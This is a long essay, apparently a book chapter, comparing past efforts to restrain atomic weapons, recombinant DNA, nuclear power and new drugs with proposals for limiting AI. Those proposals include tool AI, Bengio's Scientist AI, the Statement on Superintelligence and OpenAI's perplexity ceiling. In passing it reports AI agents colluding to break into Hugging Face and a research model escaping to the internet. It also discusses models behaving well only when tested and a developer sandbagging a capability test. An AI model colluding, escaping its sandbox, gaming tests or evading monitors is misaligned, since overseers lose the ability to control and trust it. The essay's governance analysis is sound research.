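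## What earlier dangerous technologies teach about caution and delay

People tried to stop, slow or screen dangerous technologies before AI. In 1946 the United States proposed international ownership of atomic energy, but the plan failed. In 1974 biologists paused some of their own genetic engineering experiments, then resumed them under new rules. Governments have licensed nuclear power plants and approved new drugs for decades, and both systems have lasted despite strong commercial pressure, though they have had drawbacks.

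### The Baruch Plan

Early in 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and a government committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a way to give up that monopoly. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes their plan for an international authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and control all dangerous atomic work. Countries would be limited to peaceful uses, under licence. The committee's advisers doubted that inspection alone would work, because most of the steps towards a reactor are also steps towards a bomb. They also wanted the authority to do its own research, because inspectors who fell behind the science would not recognise a threat.

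President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The negotiations then broke down over which side would give something up first (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*). The American plan proceeded in stages, starting with a survey of raw materials. The United States would hand over information and plants as each stage required and destroy its bombs once safeguards were working, but it never said at which stage that would be, and it could keep making bombs in the meantime. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that every country first ban the bomb and destroy its stock within three months, with a system of control to follow.

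Either order of disarmament and inspection would have left one side exposed. The Soviet order would have required the United States to give up the weapon that offset a much larger Soviet army, in return for a promise of inspection later. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium and research while the United States kept its bombs and could still walk away. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only two cards and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where the Soviet Union was weak.

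The dispute about the veto was partly about time. Lilienthal's advisers estimated that a country that seized an atomic plant would need about a year to build a threatening number of bombs, giving other countries time to go to war. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months, too short for a debate in the Security Council. But the United States had itself insisted on a veto when the United Nations was founded, and the Soviet Union could expect to lose most Security Council votes. On December 31, 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission approved a report based largely on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

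Wu puts much of the blame for the Baruch Plan's failure on American diplomacy. The negotiators gave little thought to what Moscow could accept, and American estimates of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years. But Soviet archives suggest that better diplomacy would have achieved little. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Stalin accepted international inspection in principle in November 1946, but Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly never have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude that the plan faced too many obstacles for better policymaking to save it.

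A weaker system came later. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material but doesn't own the industry, and a 1968 treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites an argument that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Satellites, seismic sensors and air sampling later let each side monitor the other without sending in inspectors. By then the arms race had produced tens of thousands of warheads.

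The problem of who moves first is almost the same for AI. A country that opens its data centres to inspectors before its rivals slow down reveals secrets it can't take back. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker in other ways, because private companies lead in AI and a finished model is a file that a thief can copy. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more bombs bring little advantage once a country can retaliate after any attack, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. Rivals in AI might therefore never reach the kind of balance that eventually made a nuclear treaty possible.

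The atomic programme also shows that a bottleneck may not last. Baruch's authority was to control uranium because people thought rich ore was rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found far more of it. Plans to control AI through its chips rely on a similar bottleneck. Secrecy did not last either. Hatz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that Soviet spying defeated even the security at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb. Ord therefore expects a leading AI developer's rivals to stay close behind, which is another reason to doubt Bostrom's plan of hurrying to AGI and pausing there.

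### The recombinant DNA pause and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Some feared that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine other American scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking colleagues around the world to stop two kinds of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One kind gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other gave them genes from animal viruses.

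No breach of the pause is known, although nobody policed it. Few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and a scientist who cheated would have had trouble publishing the results. The pause was also expected to be temporary, because the same group had called for an international meeting to decide what should follow.

That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. The roughly 140 attendees, most of them biologists, replaced the pause with graded containment, which required precautions in proportion to each experiment's estimated risk. Physical containment ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms with filtered air. Biological containment meant using bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. According to *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, this scheme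 became the model for the guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing research grants, and it began relaxing them in the late 1970s as experience showed that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

It is hard to say how much harm the pause prevented, since the feared accident may never have been likely. But it gave scientists time to design precautions, and it delayed most of those scientists by only months.

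Commercial interest put the rules under more strain. According to the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), nobody had yet put the technique to practical use. In 1977, several groups were racing to make insulin in bacteria. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. A Harvard team took its work to a high-containment laboratory in Britain but produced rat insulin instead of human insulin. Genentech, a start-up that took no federal grants, won the race in 1978 with a gene that chemists had built from scratch, which avoided the restrictions on human genes.

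Homeland Security Newswire draws a contrast with AI, arguing that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. Its example is the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. AI companies are already well past the stage that biology had reached in 1975. AI is also harder to contain than a weakened bacterium, because AI agents can look for a way out, and the ones that broke into Hugging Face found one.

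Still, an advantage of graded containment over a simple pause is that researchers know what they must do to resume, so those who want to continue have a reason to work on the precautions.

### The price of nuclear caution

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every American nuclear power plant and stations its own inspectors there, much as embedded evaluators would work inside an AI company. The plants have an excellent safety record. Even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 released so little radiation that official studies found no detectable effect on public health. The plants are also cheap to run, at about $34 per megawatt-hour in 2024, according to figures in Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*.

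Nuclear reactors are expensive to build. The newest American ones, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, or $15,700 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $898 per kilowatt for a gas plant in 2023. American nuclear output has stayed flat since 2000, while output from gas has more than tripled.

Pielke blames regulation for much of the difference. The NRC can order design changes during construction, and it did so widely after Three Mile Island. For reactors already under construction then and later finished, the median cost was 2.8 times that of earlier plants. Pielke, citing a 2016 study by Lovering and colleagues, traces the increase to physical rework rather than interest payments. NRC staff have estimated that rules requiring builders to document every weld and cable add another 15 to 25 percent to construction costs.

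Even so, regulation can't explain the whole cost. Without the documentation rules, Vogtle would still have cost more than $12,500 per kilowatt, about 14 times the cost of gas. Pielke himself notes that Vogtle's builders started with an unfinished design, trained about 30,000 workers who had never built a reactor, and bought parts from suppliers who had forgotten how to make them. At times 40 to 80 percent of components failed their tests. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) attributes over half of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising labor. That finding doesn't settle the dispute, because strict rules are one reason builders need so many supervisors.

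Pielke's figure for slow licensing is less convincing. He estimates that each extra year of review before construction adds about $315 per kilowatt, but he gets this by charging a year's interest on the full $10 billion price of a plant. A developer has spent little of that money before construction starts. A delay halfway through construction costs far more, because the developer has already spent billions on a plant that isn't earning anything yet.

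Stein argues in *The NRC's Problem Isn't Caution. It's Architecture* that how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes decisions matters more than how cautious it is. The law required the agency to help atomic energy make the greatest contribution to the general welfare. For decades the NRC took that to mean preventing accidents, and left the benefits of nuclear power out of its decisions. Commissioners who disagreed about other goals had no shared way to weigh them, so they delayed. When only three of the five seats are filled, one commissioner can block a decision indefinitely by not voting.

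The benefits that the agency left out include lives saved. *Electricity Generation and Health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007) estimates that coal power in Europe causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly from air pollution, and nuclear power less than 0.1. At those rates, a one-gigawatt reactor that replaces coal power saves about 200 lives a year, but regulators don't have to account for the deaths that occur when the reactor isn't built.

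Nuclear plants and large AI data centres are both expensive and hard to hide, which makes them easy to license. But a reactor can't be copied overnight, as an AI model can, and even serious reactor accidents contaminate a region rather than the world. This justifies more caution about the most dangerous AI than about reactors. Nuclear power is a better guide to how to be cautious than to how much caution AI needs. An AI regulator that set its tests before a training run began would impose much lower costs than one that changed them midway. Vogtle also shows that an industry can lose its skills when it stops building, so a pause in AI would be easier to reverse if researchers spent it studying and testing existing models.

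### The two errors in drug approval

A regulator can approve a drug that does harm or hold back one that would have helped. Thalidomide is the classic case of the first mistake. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. By the time the company withdrew it in late 1961, it had caused severe birth defects, often missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 children worldwide.

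The United States largely avoided thalidomide's birth defects because of Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the law at that time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey kept ruling that the application was incomplete, which restarted the clock. She was concerned about the thin safety data and, later, reports of nerve damage in adults. She didn't know about the birth defects, but the delay still prevented many of them. Meanwhile, the manufacturer had given the drug to about 20,000 Americans in loosely run trials, and at least 17 affected children were born in the United States.

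In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company must wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, and must show that the drug works as well as that it is safe. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had since fallen from about 40 a year to 16. He blamed the law, but drug discovery was slowing elsewhere too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and threefold in Britain. On that comparison, the stricter American rules may have halved the number of new drugs per dollar, and a worldwide slowdown may explain the rest of the decline.

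Later research measured the harm from delayed drug approval in years of life. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers and came with deadlines. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approval saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs approved in the same period took at most 56,000. The agency achieved most of that gain by hiring enough people to read the applications, without lowering its standard of proof. But the deadlines carried a risk. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later.

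The standard for approving a drug should depend on what patients lose by waiting. A trial normally counts as a success only if a useless drug would have had less than a 2.5 percent chance of doing so well. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the threshold that would do the least total harm for different diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had no good treatment, it was about 24 to 28 percent. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, stricter than the FDA's 2.5 percent. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator could accept more uncertainty about a narrow system that designs cancer drugs than about a general agent that writes advertisements.

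A drug regulator can balance the risk of approving a harmful drug against the risk of delaying a useful one because it judges many drugs and can withdraw the bad ones, but nobody could withdraw an AI that had caused extinction. Drug trials also protect the public by giving a new drug to a few volunteers first. An AI test can affect outsiders, as the Hugging Face break-in did, so some checks on AI have to come before testing begins.

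Drug regulators and AI companies also have different incentives. The public blames FDA officials for approving a drug as harmful as thalidomide but rarely for approving a cure late, so officials lean towards delay, while an AI company that approves its own model leans towards speed.

### Where restraint lasted

The four technologies differ from AI, and from one another, in ways that affect how well restraint can work:

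| | Commercial stakes | Ease of copying | Visibility | Can a mistake be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic weapons, 1946** | Small | Hard without uranium and large plants | Mines and plants, with access | Not after use |
| **Recombinant DNA, 1975** | Small at first | Easy for a trained biologist | Low | Not if an organism spreads |
| **Nuclear power** | Large | Hard | High | Partly, at great expense |
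| **New drugs** | Large | Often easy, but patents forbid it | High once on sale | Sales can stop, but injuries remain |
| **Frontier AI** | Very large | Training is hard, copying a model is easy | High for big data centres, low for software | Not once others hold the model |

Drug companies have accepted years of compulsory trials despite large commercial stakes, because neither they nor their rivals can sell a drug in the American market without the FDA's approval. They also lose less by waiting than they otherwise would, because patents stop competitors from copying a drug during the trials, and since 1984 American law has extended patents to make up for some of the lost time. An AI developer that waits has no such protection, and a rival can use the time to catch up, partly by distillation. A licensing system for AI would probably last longer if it offered developers similar protection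 in return for waiting.

Inspection also has to benefit the people being inspected more than it harms them. A drug company shows its trial data to the FDA without showing it to competitors. Stalin had no inspector he could trust to keep Soviet secrets, and the superpowers made more progress on arms control once they could watch each other from a distance. American and Chinese AI developers are in a similar position, which favors checks that reveal little, such as counting chips, over checks that require access to a model's parameters.

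The purely voluntary pause in biology lasted about seven months and involved a small group of scientists with little money at stake. It is only one case, but it suggests that a voluntary pause in AI would be most useful for the few months that governments need to write binding rules. The NIH could later relax its guidelines because each year of safe experiments was evidence that the next year's would be safe too. A safe record is weaker evidence with AI, because a new model may be able to do things that no earlier model could.

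## Choosing which kinds of AI to build

Because the safety of earlier AI models is weak evidence that the next one will be safe, some proposals would keep developers from building the most dangerous systems. Several rule out a kind of AI, usually autonomous systems that can do almost any job. Others limit how capable any AI may become.

### Tool AI

Tool AI does the tasks people give it and leaves them to decide what happens next. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example in 2012, because it finds the best route but doesn't drive the car. Anthony Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, makes a detailed case for building only tool AI. He is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

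He thinks the danger comes from combining three properties. TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, which draws on an interview with him, lists them as intelligence (performing at or above the human level), generality (doing so in many fields) and autonomy (pursuing goals independently). AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold, is highly intelligent but does only one thing. A driverless car is autonomous but can only drive. An ordinary chatbot can discuss almost anything but responds only when prompted. A system with all three could do a person's whole job unsupervised, and it would be hard to stop if it pursued the wrong goal.

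Aguirre would close the "gates" to that combination, at least for a while. His rules get stricter as a system has more of the properties. A developer whose system is strong in two of them would have to register it and present a safety case before release. If it is strong in all three, the developer would also have to get approval before training and build in an off switch that nobody can remove. He would also cap training compute, and countries could raise the cap only by agreement.

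In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that society can do all this without giving up the promise of AI. Narrow tools have already found candidate drugs. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Jonathan Stokes and colleagues trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules to predict whether a molecule stops the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They then used it to rank about 6,000 known compounds. One high-ranking compound, which they named halicin, killed several drug-resistant bacteria and cleared infections in mice. The researchers chose the question and ran every experiment themselves.

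How much medicine would lose without autonomous AI depends on which stages of drug development take the most time. Suppose that a drug takes five years to discover and eight years to test in patients. AI tools that halve the discovery time would cut the total from 13 years to 10.5, and autonomous agents that reduce discovery to six months would cut it to 8.5. The agents would save two more years than the tools, but neither could skip the eight years of trials. Medicine would lose more without agents if they found drugs that people using tools would never find.

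### Comprehensive AI services

The proposal by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, gives up much less capability than Aguirre's. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job with limited time and compute. Some services would design and train new ones. The collection could therefore reach superintelligent ability in every field, and speed up its own improvement, without any single system pursuing long-term goals across all fields.

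A project to develop a cancer drug this way might use one service to search the literature for proteins to target. Others would design molecules, predict their side effects and plan experiments, while separately trained systems looked for mistakes. People would choose the target and decide whether to begin trials. Each service would stop after delivering its result, so it would gain nothing by resisting shutdown.

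This is safe only if the services stay separate. A group of supposedly isolated agents teamed up to break into Hugging Face, which suggests that the services may not. Drexler has since argued that developers can make collusion difficult by using systems with different training and information, and by having some systems expose the faults of others. OpenAI's agents were all taking the same company's test, so the break-in casts more doubt on ordinary isolation than on the measures Drexler proposes.

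The industry has also taken a different route from the one he described. Developers found it efficient to train one general model on an enormous range of material and then adapt it to many jobs. As a result, a system that does a narrow task today often has broad abilities the task doesn't need.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for research behind modern AI, wants to build AI without goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't act. It has a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely different answers to a question are. Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero that year to develop the idea.

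Current models learn to imitate text by people, who have goals, and then learn from rewards for pleasing users or finishing tasks. Bengio worries that both kinds of training can produce goals that nobody intended, including self-preservation. A Scientist AI would instead weigh each theory by how plausible it is in light of the data, and average their predictions:

*P*(answer) = Σ *P*(theory | data) × *P*(answer | theory)

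Suppose an AI agent is about to install an unfamiliar program, and its operator asks a Scientist AI how likely this is to cause harm. The Scientist AI gives 70 percent weight to a theory that implies a 1 percent chance of harm, and 30 percent weight to a rival theory that implies a 40 percent chance. The weighted average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 40, or 12.7 percent, so an operator who tolerates at most 5 percent would block the installation. A system that used only the likelier theory would have put the risk at 1 percent, below the operator's limit.

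Bengio and his colleagues want to use Scientist AI as this kind of guardrail on agents, as well as for research. In medicine, it could show scientists which experiment would teach them most. If one theory implies that a tumour depends on a certain protein and another that it doesn't, blocking the protein would help show which theory is right. Scientists would run the experiment and add the result to the data.

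Their paper is a research plan. The averaging is much harder in a real system than in this example because nobody can list every possible theory. The system has to approximate, and it could miss the one theory under which an action is disastrous. Predictions can also affect outcomes. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on it. If training rewarded a system when its forecasts came true, it could learn to influence events to match them. Training it only on data from the past would remove that incentive.

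### Why agents tend to replace tools

The writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known objection to tool AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argues that a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice, so a company that lets its AI act directly will often beat one that doesn't. He also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to read, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more than one that can't. Programming has gone the way he predicted. Early AI tools suggested the next line of code, but the leading companies now sell agents that write and test whole programs.

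Users can also turn a tool into an agent. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT. His program prompted GPT-4 for the next step towards a goal, carried it out, fed back the result and repeated the process. Someone could do the same with a Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it which action would most likely achieve a goal.

Auto-GPT often got stuck repeating the same steps, partly because OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 for long tasks. Developers have since made much better agents by training models on such tasks. A ban on that training would leave users with weaker agents, but it would offer less protection as the underlying models improved. This is a reason to regulate intelligence and generality as well as autonomy, as Aguirre proposes.

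Aguirre wants governments to set limits and isn't relying on tools to win in an open market. Keep The Future Human, the website for his essay, compares these limits to existing ones on nuclear technology and the bioengineering of humans. If the limits applied to every company, AI developers might accept them the way drug companies accept compulsory trials.

Drexler's approach depends less on the law, because people wouldn't have to approve every step. If a two-year drug project needs ten major decisions and each takes a person one day, human control adds ten days. This could fail badly in cyber defence, where a day's delay may give an attacker time to finish. Tools are therefore most competitive in slow, expensive work, which is mostly what medicine and science involve.

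Recent progress in mathematics gives some support to both sides. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes how staff gave the company's models open mathematical problems for more than a year and began getting groundbreaking results after upgrading to a stronger model. People chose the problems, so the model didn't need its own aims to advance the field. But it was a very capable general model, and anyone with suitable access could run it as an agent.

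### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The preamble also welcomes AI tools for the health and prosperity they may bring, and the prohibition wouldn't apply to them.

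Bengio signed, along with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. So did people who agree on little else, including President Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not.

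The institute also released a poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64 percent thought that superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, and 5 percent favored fast development without regulation. The poll suggests that the public condition was far from met in the United States. But a campaigning organisation commissioned it, and few respondents can have thought about the subject for long.

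Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that governments couldn't turn such a vague statement into policy. He also argued that researchers can't prove a superintelligence safe without building one somewhere, so a ban would end up giving some official body a monopoly on building it. That body would hold the kind of power that many signatories fear. Ball's objection about a monopoly is serious if Bostrom is right that the most useful safety research needs the finished system, but weaker if researchers can learn most of what they need from less capable models.

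Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks it can be built safely and fears that authoritarian states would build it first. Russell replied to the general charge of extremism by saying that the statement simply asked for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think could cause extinction, and was not a ban in the usual sense.

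The vagueness matters most for the scientific condition. If 80 percent of researchers think a proposed superintelligence carries no risk and the other 20 percent put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent, someone who trusts them all equally should put the risk at 6 percent, so even a large majority may not be enough. But vague wording can sometimes be clarified later, as when the FDA worked out which trials would count as "substantial evidence" under the 1962 drug law.

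A ban could also become permanent because nobody ever meets the conditions for lifting it. The loss would be smaller here than under a ban on all advanced AI, since AI tools could still deliver some of the cures. The prohibition would also be hard to enforce, because the statement defines superintelligence by what a finished system can do, and a developer could build one before anyone knew. An enforceable version would need some measure that gives a warning during training.

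### OpenAI's rising ceiling

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026 by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

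Altman and Brockman argue that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what people intend, if it vastly exceeds their understanding. People might approve its plans without being able to judge them. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders control of the future, and they think every frontier developer should make the same commitment.

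The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists and the public agree to allow it. Altman and Brockman would let developers continue up to an agreed limit, then stop until they had better safeguards. They hope shared standards will protect careful companies. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at what they call "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards.

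They want the first threshold to be based on monitorability, which means how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. Developers now rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to get worse as capabilities grow. He also expects models to become better at recognising when they are being trained or tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. He suggests a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example of what developers might have to achieve before going further.

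### How perplexity works

To measure capability, OpenAI's leaders favor perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen before. A model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens:

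log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

perplexity = *e*^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gave the correct tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 50, 25, 80 and 40 percent. Their product is 0.04, so the log-perplexity is −ln(0.04)/4, or 0.80, and the perplexity is 2.24. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.24 equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

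Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on its own internal code. If he uses natural logarithms, as is usual, they translate as follows:

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| **GPT-4** | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| **A later, unnamed model** | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
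| **Level that Pachocki expects to matter next** | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Not yet known |

Developers track this number throughout training, so they could see a limit approaching and stop. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a cap on compute would miss. Pachocki thinks AI could start producing large numbers of these improvements as soon as 2027, faster than researchers can improve monitoring.

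But the score doesn't show which abilities a model will have. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which would appear at which level. Researchers at Google DeepMind have also cautioned that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

### Comparing companies and counting reasoning

Scores from two companies are comparable only if both use the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way, as Mint's *What is perplexity metric* explains. In the example above, the model gave the whole passage a probability of 0.04. If another company's model gave it the same probability but divided it into three tokens, its log-perplexity would be −ln(0.04)/3, or 1.07 instead of 0.80, even though both models predicted the passage equally well.

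Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested bits per byte as a remedy. This measure divides the total uncertainty by the size of the text in bytes instead of by the number of tokens. If the passage is 16 bytes long, both models score log₂(25)/16, or 0.29 bits per byte.

The score also depends on the choice of text, since a model trained mainly on code will do better on code than an equally capable one trained mainly on novels. OpenAI measures its scores on its own private code, so outsiders can't verify them, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) noted. Microsoft's score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model can be compared with OpenAI's only because OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test text and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. If developers published a common test, it could leak into their training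 data, and models would then score well by remembering it.

More seriously, perplexity doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Suppose a model assigns a 5 percent probability to the correct answer to a hard sum when it has to answer at once, and 95 percent after writing out the steps. The perplexity test uses existing text and doesn't let the model write anything first, so this improvement doesn't change the score.

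OpenAI's own history shows how much this can hide. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although almost three years separate them. Nearly all of the improvement between them came from later training and longer reasoning. GPT-4.5, a larger model that came out before GPT-5.2, scored better than either. A limit set between those scores would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.2, which was far better at mathematics and programming. (Mowshowitz mentions a possible complication, which is that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during this period.)

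Perplexity also can't measure how far an AI exceeds people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people did worse at this task than even fairly small models of the time. By this measure, AI passed humans long before it could do most of their work.

Equal improvements in the score also don't correspond to equal gains in capability. Part of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity can't fall to zero, and nobody knows where the floor is. If the floor were 0.60, an improvement from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove a fifth of the avoidable error, and one from 0.70 to 0.66 would remove two-fifths. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger gains in intelligence, so each increase in the ceiling would need to be smaller than the last.

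### Where the limit lies and who enforces it

Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that they don't say who would check compliance, what would follow a breach or what specific role governments would have. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. He and Brockman think society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't suggest how society would decide.

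The safety milestone is just as undefined. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Pachocki hadn't specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A successor to chain-of-thought monitors could be a method that catches half of hidden misbehavior or nearly all of it. If the companies choose the standard themselves, they will have reason to choose one they can soon meet.

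A published score would not be enough, because a developer under a ceiling gains by making its model look worse than it is. It could flatten the model's probabilities during the test, for example by lowering the correct token's probability from 80 to 50 percent. This would raise the perplexity, but the model would still rank the same token first. An embedded evaluator with access to the model could catch this by running the test independently. The evaluator would also have to examine training and reasoning that the score doesn't measure.

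Companies that share a standard are still tempted to race, as the two-company example showed. Without a penalty, they would keep to the agreement only if they valued future cooperation or feared disaster enough. Amodei would instead write limits into law, and Plan A would set a ceiling through an international agreement.

A breach would also leave a dangerous model in existence, and a fine alone would let the developer keep it. An order to delete the model or lock it away would take away most of what the developer gained, although the developer would still know how to train another.

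## Slowing development within one country

A limit on what AI may do does not determine how quickly developers may approach that limit. A government can set the pace for companies on its territory without waiting for a treaty. Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government could do this for most of them. So far, these developers have slowed down only voluntarily.

### From a pause to pacing

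In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI developer to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio, Musk and thousands of others signed it, but no major developer stopped. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense then because developers had no good use for the extra time. The models of 2023 could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

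His argument covers only safety research. The 2023 letter also called for new regulators, and a government that had started setting one up then might now have the kind of agency his proposals need.

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked the government to prepare for a slowdown. Dean Ball, who criticized the Statement on Superintelligence, was one of them. In a comment reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball says he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's, so it would apply only after progress had accelerated.

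In September, Amodei went further. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in also worried him, and he warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed that companies first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that he wants limited antitrust exemptions to allow such agreements. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

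### What the companies paused

OpenAI has paused twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company halted frontier training and moved resources to safety after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says it stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. In September, Altman told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

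OpenAI soon paused again, without its rivals. In late September it stopped training and testing its most capable models, after a research model had exploited a faulty setting and briefly reached the internet. It resumed on October 1, after cutting off internet access for frontier models in training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

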